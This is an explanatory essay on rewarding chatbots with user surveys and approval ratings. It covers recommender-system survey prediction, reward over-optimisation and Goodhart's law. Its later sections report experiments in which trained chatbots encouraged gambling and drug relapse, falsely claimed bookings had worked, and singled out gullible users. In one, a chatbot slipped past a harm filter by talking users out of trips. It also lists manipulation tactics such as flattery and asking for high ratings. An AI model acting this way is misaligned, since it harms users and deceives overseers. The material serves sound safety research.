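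In one of their checks, the network predicted answers about as well from the user's history and context as from the features of the item, and did better with both. In other words, some users are easier to please than others. A chatbot's reward model could likewise predict ratings accurately by learning that people who ask for recipes give higher ratings than people who ask about divorce. To choose between two replies to the same person, the model has to predict which reply she would rate higher, and overall accuracy is weak evidence that it can.

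Predicting missing survey answers can also bring back the behavioural signals that the survey was meant to improve on. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking random users how well a video matches their interests, then predicting the answers for other videos using the main ranking model's existing predictions as inputs. If satisfied users usually finished the videos they rated, the system can predict a high rating for a new video largely because it expects people to finish it.

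### Combining the predicted answer with other rewards

Christakopoulou and colleagues multiplied engagement by predicted satisfaction:

reward = engagement × ŝ if ŝ is above 0.75, and 0 otherwise

If engagement is ten minutes of viewing, a video with ŝ = 0.76 gets a reward of 7.6 and one with ŝ = 0.74 gets zero. The researchers first tried multiplying by ŝ without the cut-off, which reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement. They then trained the recommender with REINFORCE, an RL algorithm that adjusts the probability of each past choice in proportion to the reward that followed it. They started with engagement alone as the reward and added predicted satisfaction once the imputation network was working properly.

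Developers of language models more often add rewards together. With a KL penalty, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ w₁ · r₁(x, y) + w₂ · r₂(x, y) + … ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here r₁ could be the predicted wellbeing answer for reply y to message x, and r₂ an accuracy score from a separate model. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much of one reward the policy can give up to gain some of the other. The KL penalty works as it does with a single reward.

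Take the man who asks whether to quit his job, and suppose both rewards run from 0 to 1.

| Reply | Predicted wellbeing | Accuracy | Total, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total, weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You've outgrown the place" | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| "How long would your savings last?" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The flattering reply gets the higher reward once wellbeing has more than 62.5% of the weight. The developer can't determine the right weight from the survey answers. Recommender companies often want the weights that maximize long-term retention, although Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to estimate them. A company that chose its weights this way would be using the wellbeing score to increase retention.

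Li and colleagues give the solution to the one-reward version of this objective, and it also holds for a weighted sum r:

π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The optimal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either reply and the weights are equal, so the totals differ by 0.1. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy gives the savings reply about 2.7 times as often as the flattering one. With β at 0.02, it gives it about 150 times as often. The KL penalty applies equally whether the reward is right or wrong, so a prediction error of 0.1 changes those odds as much as a real difference of 0.1.

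Kuaishou's method, called EASQ, leaves out the explicit reward. It adds three losses:

total loss = L_main + λ₁ · L_satis + λ₂ · L_DPO

L_main trains the main ranking model to order videos according to clicks, viewing and similar behaviour. L_satis trains a separate satisfaction network to rank videos with better questionnaire answers above those with worse ones. This network has its own small set of parameters so that the much larger volume of behavioural data doesn't outweigh the answers. L_DPO transfers the questionnaire preferences to the main model using direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse items without a separate reward model. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the influence of the two questionnaire losses.

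Direct preference optimisation normally compares the policy with a frozen copy of the starting model, which corresponds to π₀ in the KL penalty. Li and colleagues replace that copy with the satisfaction network, which keeps updating as answers arrive. This helps the system follow changing tastes but removes a fixed reference point that would limit how far the recommender can drift over months.

### What happened in live tests

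All three companies compared users of the new system with users of the old one, and survey answers improved each time.

| Change against the old system | Christakopoulou and colleagues (Google) | Li and colleagues (Kuaishou, two settings) | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable answers | +0.48% | +0.93% and +0.53% | +5.4% |
| Unfavourable answers | −1.89% | −0.65% and −1.13% | −6.84% |
| Engagement | +0.23% satisfying, −0.93% unsatisfying | +0.56% and +0.46% watch time | +5.2% overall |

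In Google's test, which ran for more than a month, likes rose by 0.53% and dismissals fell by 3.03%. The survey model was not trained on either, so these changes are decent evidence that people preferred the new recommendations. The main measure, satisfying engagement, was less independent. Survey answers were so rare that the team used another model to predict them. That model had a different design and different inputs from the imputation network, but the researchers suspect that the logistic loss may have outperformed a squared loss because it was closer to the loss used to train the measuring model. They give no margin of error for the changes in actual survey answers.

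Kuaishou's test lasted seven days. Li and colleagues also compared the questionnaire answers with behaviour, and found that people engaged less than usual with videos they called unsatisfying. This shows that the answers aren't random, but not that satisfied viewers are better off. All three tests found that training on a survey about videos improves answers to that survey, but this doesn't show that it improves people's lives.

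### When the prediction becomes the target

After imputation, the policy trains on predicted answers, and real answers affect it only through the predictor. The policy can therefore exploit any systematic mistake in the predictor, even if every respondent told the truth.

Suppose that in the surveyed conversations, replies with careful reasoning usually ended by reminding users that the choice was theirs, and users gave these replies 5s because of the reasoning. The predictor has only the text and the scores, so it may link the 5s to the reminder, which is easier to detect than careful reasoning. The policy can then get a high predicted score by adding the reminder to careless replies, even though users rated hardly any replies like that in the survey. When further training keeps raising the predicted score while the real score stalls or falls, researchers call it reward over-optimisation.

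Published accuracy figures are low enough to allow such mistakes. When Meta's model classifies a video as matching a user's interests, users' survey answers agree 63.2% of the time, up from 48.3% with the older rule. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlated at around 0.2 with actual answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. Much of the rest may be mood and other noise that no model could predict. Errors of that kind tend to cancel out over many answers, but errors that favour a particular kind of reply don't. Several platforms also said that how well the same survey model worked depended on whether the subject was, for example, cats or politics. A chatbot's predictor could be accurate on average because most conversations are about code and recipes, but poor at predicting how people will feel about marriage advice.

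One precaution is to act only on confident predictions. Bakhshi and colleagues' system promotes a video if the predicted probability of a favourable answer is above 0.76, demotes it if the probability is below 0.38, and otherwise leaves its ranking alone. They chose these thresholds so that about 80% of promotions and 60% of demotions would be correct, so the system still makes mistakes.

Another is to keep surveying people about the new policy's output and refit the predictor. The Google recommender trained continuously, and new interactions entered its data in less than 24 hours. If the survey comes a month after the conversation, the developer can't correct the predictor's mistake about a new kind of reply for at least a month, and the policy may keep exploiting it until then.

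### What surveys can move

Most of what is known about how surveys affect these businesses comes from testimony. Cunningham and colleagues added public and leaked documents where they could, but outsiders can't check many of the claims, and several of the 18 participants in their workshop worked for companies that use these methods.

The paper distinguishes item-level surveys, which ask about one post or video, from user-level surveys, which ask about a person's overall experience or life. Several platforms said that at least one of their models of item-level answers correlated with long-term retention. Some of their other surveys didn't, and the result depended on the survey's wording and how the platform defined retention. The paper found no clear public evidence on this.

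Bakhshi and colleagues have since supplied some. They tested whether one survey answer helps predict if a user will come back the next day.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| Adding "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
| Adding "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 78.2% |
| Adding "How likely or unlikely are you to return… to view more posts like this?" | 83.0% |

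Only the last question, which asks people directly about returning, made a significant difference. When the company used predicted answers to that question in its ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. Meta, however, reports better retention from using its interest survey in ranking. Both results can be true, since an answer about one video may barely predict whether someone returns tomorrow, while a whole feed of better-matched videos brings more people back.

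For a company that wants retention, the most useful survey question may be how likely users are to come back. A man who consults a chatbot every night because he still can't decide about his job could truthfully answer "very likely", and a reward built on that answer would favour whatever keeps him undecided.

User-level surveys are closer to a wellbeing report, but changes to ranking barely affect their results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, such changes typically shift broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general wellbeing between users with its new "meaningful social interaction" ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on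 general wellbeing. One platform concluded that "a narrow scope works", meaning that it is easier to reduce a specific bad experience, such as teenagers getting unwanted messages from strangers, than to make people generally happier.

A developer should expect small average effects, even though a chatbot that gives personal advice may affect its users more than the order of posts in a feed does. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a small average can hide a larger effect on some people.

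### One answer for a week of conversations

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions deserve credit or blame for a later result. *Surveys Without Questions* (Sinha, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes it for an online shop. If a customer clicks ten times and then rates the website, the rating covers all ten clicks, and nobody can tell from it which click annoyed her.

A weekly wellbeing survey makes this much harder. Suppose a woman has 30 conversations with a chatbot in a week, about recipes, spreadsheets and whether to send her sister an angry message. On Sunday she rates her week 2 out of 5. The simplest rule gives all 30 conversations a reward of 2. With enough users this can work, because recipe conversations will be about as common in good weeks as in bad ones, while harmful advice will be slightly more common in bad weeks. But the effect of one conversation is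 hard to separate from the effects of the other 29 and of everything else that happened to her that week.

RL often uses a discount factor, γ, which reduces the credit for an action with each step between it and the reward. With γ at 0.9, a conversation 20 steps before the survey gets 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the credit the last one gets. This suits cases where recent actions matter most. If the woman sent the angry message on Monday and asked about soup on Sunday, discounting would assign most of the blame to the conversation about soup.

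Even deciding whether a whole new version of the chatbot is better takes a lot of people. If wellbeing scores have standard deviation σ and the new version moves the average by δ, the number of users needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.02, n is about 39,000 per group. If 2% of users answer, the developer has to invite nearly two million people per group. By the same formula, if Facebook had split its 100,000 respondents evenly, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 0.018 standard deviations, so its null result is fairly informative about the average user.

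If people's earlier and later scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score cuts the required sample to about 20,000 people per group, but the developer then has to link each person's answers. Either way, a test of this size gives a single result for one version of the model, while RL needs a reward for each of millions of replies.

This gives developers a strong reason to switch to signals that are more frequent and arrive sooner. They might ask about each conversation as it ends, predict the weekly answer from the text, or count return visits. Sinha and colleagues trained a system without any survey answers. It gives a reward of 1 for a purchase and 0 for every other click, learns how much each click raises the expected reward, and uses that increase as a proxy for the customer's rating. Every click gets a score, which solves the credit problem, but the score measures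 progress towards a sale. The researchers report reasonable agreement with real survey ratings, which is plausible in a shop, where many customers came to buy something, but a chatbot conversation about a sister has no equivalent of a purchase.

Kuaishou's later work also relies on denser signals. In *Uncertainty as Remedy*, Shao, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a recommender on clicks, viewing time and other behaviour, and give extra weight to videos on which these signals conflict. Their method needs no questionnaire answers beyond those a system already uses, and they report that it improves on EASQ and agrees better with questionnaires. The questionnaire serves mainly to check the result, which takes far fewer answers than training.

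## How optimisation changes what the answers mean

When training raises a survey score, only part of the rise may be wellbeing. Write a user's score as

S = W + B

where W is how much a reply improves her wellbeing and B is everything else that moves her answer, such as relief, politeness or a false belief that things went well. A developer can observe S but not W.

Suppose the chatbot drafts 16 replies to the man who is thinking of quitting his job, and the developer keeps the one that would score highest. This best-of-16 selection is a simple stand-in for training. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

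First let W and B be independent, each with variance 1. S then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so selection raises it by 1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.50. The change in W follows from how closely W moves with S:

change in W = change in S × Cov(W, S) / Var(S) = 2.50 × 1/2 = 1.25

The man is better off, but only half as much as the score suggests.

Now suppose that the replies that please him most tend to help him least. Let B have variance 4 and a correlation of −0.6 with W. Their covariance is −0.6 × 1 × 2 = −1.2, which gives

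Var(S) = 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6

Cov(W, S) = 1 − 1.2 = −0.2

change in S = 1.77 × √2.6 ≈ 2.85

change in W = 2.85 × (−0.2 / 2.6) ≈ −0.22

The score rises more than it did in the first case, but the man ends up worse off. In this model, selection lowers wellbeing whenever Cov(W, B) is less than −Var(W).

A developer could try to catch this before training by checking whether scores rise with a better measure of wellbeing. In the second case, the correlation between S and W is about −0.12, which a large enough check would detect. The check would have to compare different replies to the same person, because some people give higher scores to everything.

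### Why a gain can turn into a loss

In the normal model, W moves in the same direction however hard the developer selects. In real training, the proxy and the goal can both improve for a while before things go wrong. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how in a small worked example with three possible outputs, here called the careful, vague and flattering replies. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a spurious feature of the text also contributes to their rewards, which are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

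Suppose the starting model gives the careful reply 50% of the time, the vague one 49% and the flattering one 1%. The earlier formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives these results for different values of β.

| Weight of the KL penalty, β | Careful | Vague | Flattering | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 92% | 5% | 3% | 0.61 | 0.87 |
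| 0.005 | 48% | 0% | 52% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At first, training replaces vague replies with careful ones, and quality improves. Then the model starts giving flattering replies, which were too rare to matter when the developer checked the reward. The reward goes up in every row, so the developer can't use it to tell when to stop training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. Smaller reward models learned from its verdicts on pairs of replies, and the researchers then optimised against the small models while tracking the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b as fitted constants, the gold score followed

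best-of-n selection: R = d (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b·log d)

Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), and beyond d = a/b the policy is worse than before optimisation. Larger reward models and more data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. That threshold could matter for a survey that few people answer. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

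These experiments used GPT-3-era models, but later work has found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL formula also fits methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for the length of replies didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

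The newest of these laws brings in the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the true gain can't exceed

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. With 2,000 comparisons and p = 1, the logarithm is about 8.3. If p is 0.01, because replies about recipes, for example, have little relevance to a prompt about a quarrel with a sister, the logarithm is about 3.7, and allowing a KL divergence above that can't raise the ceiling. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the data part of the ceiling by only 37% when p = 1. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the best achievable gain grew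 with the square root of log M, as predicted, even after noise had reversed about a third of the labels.

Researchers have not settled whether more capable chatbots over-optimise more. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found about the same amount of over-optimisation in both. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most known reward hacking has been benign. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective about outcomes causes catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. In their model, limiting capability by the right amount produces good outcomes. The finding by Gao and colleagues is weak evidence against the view that greater capability makes the problem worse, because it comes from two small models from 2022.

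All the curves have a further limit for anyone who wants to train on wellbeing. The gold model's verdict was the truth by definition, so the experiments measured only how far a reward model strays from the feedback it learned from. A survey-based reward has another gap behind that one:

predicted score = W + B + E

where E is the reward model's error in predicting the answer. More answers shrink E, but they leave B where it was, because B is part of the answers. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) proposes estimating, before any training, how much people would gain if a developer lightly optimised a given proxy. That could expose a bad E early, but if the ratings themselves contain flattery, the forecast gain will contain it too.

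### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Gao and colleagues interpret their results with a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which divides Goodhart's law into four forms.

- **Regressional:** the score is partly noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise. The first case above, where half the gain was real, is an example.
- **Extremal:** the score tracks the goal among ordinary replies but not among unusual ones. The rare flattering reply is an example.
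- **Causal:** a feature accompanies good replies without making them good. The reminder that the choice is the user's, which a reward model may mistake for careful reasoning, is an example.
- **Adversarial:** the policy actively manipulates the measurement.

Regressional error alone can't explain a falling gold score, because under the assumptions Gao and colleagues use, the true value keeps rising with the proxy. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form. In their analysis, collecting fresh feedback between rounds of training reduces the extremal loss but not the regressional part. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial manipulation and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models were capable of it.

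### When errors can be enormous

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found that how well a KL penalty protects against errors in the reward depends on how often very large errors occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of stock market returns, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose one reply in a million gets a reward of 10,000 by mistake. A policy that gives such replies one time in a thousand raises its average reward by about 10. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.006, because 99.9% of its behaviour hasn't changed. If errors followed a normal distribution, a one-in-a-million reply would score only about 5 standard deviations above average, and the same policy would gain about 0.005 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, with heavy-tailed errors,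 a policy can reach any average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and helping users no more than that model did. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

Scores on a 1-to-5 survey can't have a heavy tail, and Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. The developer must also bound the reward model's predictions, since a network with unrestricted output could predict a 40. Bounds also discard information, since a user could give a 1 to either a wasted afternoon or a ruined marriage. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading system with capped rewards has no incentive to avoid huge losses.

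When the researchers tested two open reward models, the scores looked roughly normal, which makes catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for those models. The falling curves still need an explanation, because the researchers also prove that light-tailed errors are harmless if they are independent of true utility and utility has no upper limit. Their best guess is that the errors aren't independent and that replies with large errors also tend to be bad, as in the second worked case, where W and B were negatively correlated. Even if errors average zero at every level of quality, the very highest scores will go to mediocre replies if only those replies have large errors.

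### Ways to raise the score without helping

A policy can raise B in many ways. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users and saw several of them. In the table, "observed" means that a chatbot learned the behaviour from real or simulated user approval, and "inferred" means that the incentive exists but no experiment described here shows training producing the behaviour. No one has observed any of these behaviours in a chatbot trained on a wellbeing survey.

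| Route | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Telling the man he has clearly outgrown his job | Observed |
| Deference that feels like respect | Replacing a question about his savings with "you know best" | Inferred |
| Making users feel capable while doing the work | Writing a woman's message to her sister, then praising how well she handled it | Inferred |
| Lowering expectations | Saying that most family quarrels never heal, so that a cold truce feels like success | Observed in a related form |
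| Hiding failures | Saying that a flight is booked when the booking failed | Observed |
| Asking for good ratings | Saying that a 5 would help it go on supporting her | Inferred |
| Timing | Ending on a compliment and leaving bad news until after the survey | Inferred |
| Changing standards or values | Persuading her that a loving sister would never disagree with her | Inferred |

In a booking task, a chatbot learned to lower users' expectations by talking them out of trips it had failed to book. A chatbot could also raise its average satisfaction score by discouraging unhappy users from answering the survey, which changes who replies rather than what they say.

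Some of these routes are easy to spot, because a developer can search transcripts for requests for a 5 and check claims about bookings against the booking system's records. Lowering expectations is harder to detect, because telling a woman that her sister may need months to calm down could be true and kind. Writing her message for her could also be the help she needs. Whether a reply is gaming the survey depends on facts about her life that the transcript may not contain.

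The two inferred routes that involve respect and capability seem the most likely to appear in practice, because RL reinforces behaviour that the policy already sometimes produces, and chatbots often defer to users and do their work for them. Anderson and colleagues argue that current assistants already reduce autonomy to deference by treating a user's choice as an order instead of helping the user choose. They also list over-reliance and reduced belief in one's own abilities among the harms that single-session tests miss. Training on a question about felt empowerment might reward both, because someone who has just sent an excellent message may feel more capable even if she couldn't have written it.

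### The earlier self or the later self

The last row of the table is a different kind of problem because S = W + B assumes that W has one correct value. If a chatbot changes what a person wants, the value of the same outcome depends on whether the person judges it before or after the change.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If training has rewarded her future satisfaction, the assistant may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but in a way that would have horrified her earlier self.

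To analyse such cases, the researchers extend the usual mathematics of RL. A person has a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her judgement. Each state has its own reward function R_θ, and the AI's action can change θ as well as the world. In their main example, Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, and while he feels that way each exposure has a reward of −100. The first exposure turns him into a believer, and each later one has a reward of +100. If the system adds up his reactions as they happen, the total is −100 after the first exposure, zero after the second and positive from the third onwards, so the optimal policy is to convert him.

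A developer who finds this obviously wrong needs a rule about which of Bob's judgements count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converting Bob pays off from the third exposure |
| Final reward | The person at the end, about everything | Converting Bob pays off at once |
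| Initial reward | The person at the start | If Bob starts as a believer, the system keeps him one |
| Natural shifts reward | The people he would have become without the AI | The AI can't help him improve on that path, and may still push him off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how he changes | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The person now, about the next step only | Clickbait wins, because its cost comes later |
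| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still make him unhappy |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, none of whom may do worse than without the AI | When the versions disagree, as Bob's do, doing nothing may be all that is left |

An AI system can still change a user when the user's initial self judges every outcome, although this choice looks safest because the system gains nothing by changing the judge. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek most wants to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there even after he comes to hate being a poet. Retraining doesn't reliably help, because a person whose preferences the system has locked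 in may report those preferences again.

Survey designs fall roughly into the same categories. A rating at the end of each chat is close to a myopic or real-time reward. Asking someone after a month to judge the whole episode is close to a final reward. For the woman who wanted to send her sister an angry message, that survey would count only her final view of her sister, even if the chatbot had changed it. Judging the episode against a goal she wrote down at the start is closer to an initial reward. This protects her wish to keep her relationship with her sister, but it would also hold her to that goal even if she later had good reason to drop it.

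Carroll and colleagues identify three effects of rewarding results over a longer period. Training can discover slower kinds of influence, influence that lowers the reward at first has time to make up the loss, and harm that appears late, such as the loss of trust after clickbait, starts to reduce the reward. No survey date avoids all three problems, because an early survey misses late harm and a later one can reward the first two kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of the second effect for a simple model with two sets of preferences, where a person who adopts the new set can't change back. If the changed person gives higher average rewards than the unchanged person ever could, causing the change yields more real-time reward once the period is long enough.

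The researchers chose these small examples to show that each objective can fail, so they provide little evidence of how often it would. In the examples, the AI system also has an exact model of how people's preferences work. With real people it would have to learn this model, which makes the choice harder. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose judgement counts.

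It would also be wrong to forbid all influence. The numbers in Bob's case could equally describe a man who hates exercise until he gets used to it and then wouldn't give it up. Most people would approve of a coach who got him through the first weeks, and teaching and therapy also work by changing people. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so a developer can't use it to determine which change is legitimate.

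### Whether wellbeing reports add a new problem

On one view, ordinary RLHF already has these problems. The equation S = W + B applies to a paid rater comparing two summaries as well as to a user describing her week. Raters can be flattered or misled, and Carroll and colleagues classify ordinary RLHF as close to a final reward, because people judge a reply after it has affected them. Williams and colleagues say that the problems they found may extend to any feedback, since all feedback is imperfect. A wellbeing question might even produce a smaller B than a thumbs rating, if it makes people think about their lives.

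The opposing view is that wellbeing reports measure the user's feelings, which the chatbot itself can change. If a rater wrongly approves a computer program, the program still fails when someone runs it. But if a chatbot makes a user feel more in charge of her choices, her answer saying so is accurate, and an auditor checking whether she told the truth would find nothing wrong. A user may also talk to the same chatbot about her own life for months, while a paid rater usually judges a stranger's conversation and moves on.

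The first view seems right about how training goes wrong, and the second seems right about how hard this is to notice. Many of the routes in the table leave evidence outside the survey that a developer could check, such as a failed booking or a sister who has stopped calling, but a change in feelings or values may leave none. The problem is therefore worst for questions about feeling respected or empowered, which make wellbeing surveys distinctive, and mildest for questions about whether something happened.

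## What happened when chatbots were trained on user approval

The closest evidence on how a wellbeing reward would change a chatbot comes from training on user approval. Researchers and companies have described three cases in detail: an experiment with simulated users, a trial of heart reactions at Meta, and an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew within days. Approval rose in all three, but the chatbots got worse in ways that didn't show up in the approval scores.

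### Simulated users who reward harm

Thumbs ratings are awkward training data because each one covers a single reply, while ordinary RLHF needs comparisons. In their 2024 experiment, Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that needs only single replies marked as good or bad. They ran it in a loop:

1. The current chatbot talks to a batch of simulated users, in most runs 160 for each environment (type of conversation).
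2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treat the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and discard the rest.
4. KTO makes the replies in the first group more likely and those in the second group less likely.
5. The updated chatbot talks to new users, and the loop continues until the ratings stop rising.

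The experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in four environments. The model already had safety training and behaved well in almost all conversations at the start. The last column of the table is an inference, since the experiment had no late surveys.

| Environment | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned | Would a wellbeing report a month later expose it? |
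|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user wants to give in to an urge, such as gambling or theft | Support for the urge | To encourage it and leave out the risks | Often, once the losses mount up |
| Booking: the booking tool fails where the user can't see it | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip | False bookings yes, abandoned trips probably not |
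| Advice: the user wonders whether to try something risky, such as smoking | A risky choice that felt good at first | To play down the risks so that more users went ahead | Only if the harm has appeared by then |
| Politics: the user asks about a disputed issue | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views | Probably not |

One simulated user was a pharmacist who spent much of her salary on lottery tickets and was thinking of selling medicine from work to buy more. The trained chatbot called this a temporary loan, praised her for being proactive and told her how to keep anyone from noticing.

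Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because KTO can only reinforce what the chatbot happens to produce and has no special way of searching for new behaviour. Slight differences between mostly harmless replies were apparently enough to start the process. A second algorithm, which imitates the best-rated conversations, gave similar results more slowly. Harmful replies also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

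### Harm aimed at 2% of users

In the first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad replies. This was least realistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a hard truth than get approval for a habit they know is ruining them. So the researchers had most of the simulated therapy users rate replies sensibly, and kept a minority who still rewarded bad replies and whose profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful impulses while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

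The third step of the loop may have increased the gullible users' influence. They were only 2% of users, but the top sixteenth is 6.25% of conversations, so if they were all among the most enthusiastic raters, they would supply about a third of the thumbs up. Real thumbs ratings could exaggerate a minority in the same way, because few people leave them. A survey that counted a random sample of users equally would give the gullible users less influence. But a chatbot that could tell the two groups apart would still have an incentive to treat them differently, because that would earn it the highest average rating.

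The chatbot could tell them apart without an explicit description. In follow-up tests, half of the users were gullible and the researchers varied the clues:

- When the profiles differed only in favourite colour, the chatbot learned to give harmful advice to people who liked red. It learned this faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility.
- When there was no profile and the users' messages gave only faint hints, the chatbot struggled to sort them after one message but had no trouble after two.
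- When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to find out by talking to them. It then gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gullible users and in 20% of those with everyone else.

The last test also shows that a chatbot's mistakes about who is gullible can harm people who never rewarded bad advice.

The finding about targeting applies to wellbeing surveys more directly than the particular advice does. Any question that some users answer favourably after bad advice creates the same incentive to target those users. A question about feeling respected would surely do this, since the pharmacist would probably have answered it with a 5.

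### Safety data, filters and tests

Williams and colleagues expected some fairly standard precautions to prevent most of this. The first was to continue safety training throughout. In each round, they added examples of better and worse replies from public datasets, up to 75% of the training data. This improved the chatbot's behaviour in therapy conversations only a little. The examples probably taught it to behave well in conversations like those in the datasets, which have little in common with a gambler asking his therapist for permission.

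As a second precaution, the researchers used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before they could count as thumbs up. They tried giving it a general instruction to look for harm, a longer set of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried keeping the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

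The filter failed in two ways. In the therapy and political conversations, it removed much of the problematic material, so the chatbot trained mostly on borderline cases. The chatbot still learned to give plainly harmful replies, many of which the filter then vetoed. In the booking conversations, the researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see the failed booking and that hiding the error was deception. The filter caught false claims that a booking had gone through, and the chatbot stopped making them. But the filter didn't detect the tactic the chatbot learned next, which was to cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

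That is worse in one respect, because a traveller who stays at home may never learn why, whereas he would discover a false booking at the airport.

Standard tests missed most of the change. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one. Another checks whether it praises a poem more when the user claims to have written it. A toxicity test has the model finish incomplete sentences. Training on user ratings often didn't change these scores, and when only 2% of users were gullible, the differences disappeared. Adding safety data improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, so a developer who relied on the tests would have become more confident in a chatbot that was still dangerous.

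The tests missed the harm because the benchmarks contained no users like the pharmacist. The harm did extend beyond the situations used in training. For example, a chatbot trained on the risky-advice conversations also lied about bookings. GPT-4o-mini could detect overt harm when it read conversations like those used in training, but it often missed the subtler steering. Only the developer has access to such conversations.

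### Reasons that appeal to the user's wellbeing

The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. They had trained it without written reasoning, on therapy conversations in which 10% of users were gullible. In one pair of tests, the user was a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was exhausted and afraid of losing his job. The chatbot told him to take a small dose when his profile described him as taking the therapist's words as absolute truth. When the profile instead described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, the chatbot reasoned about the dangers of relapse and other ways to cope with exhaustion.

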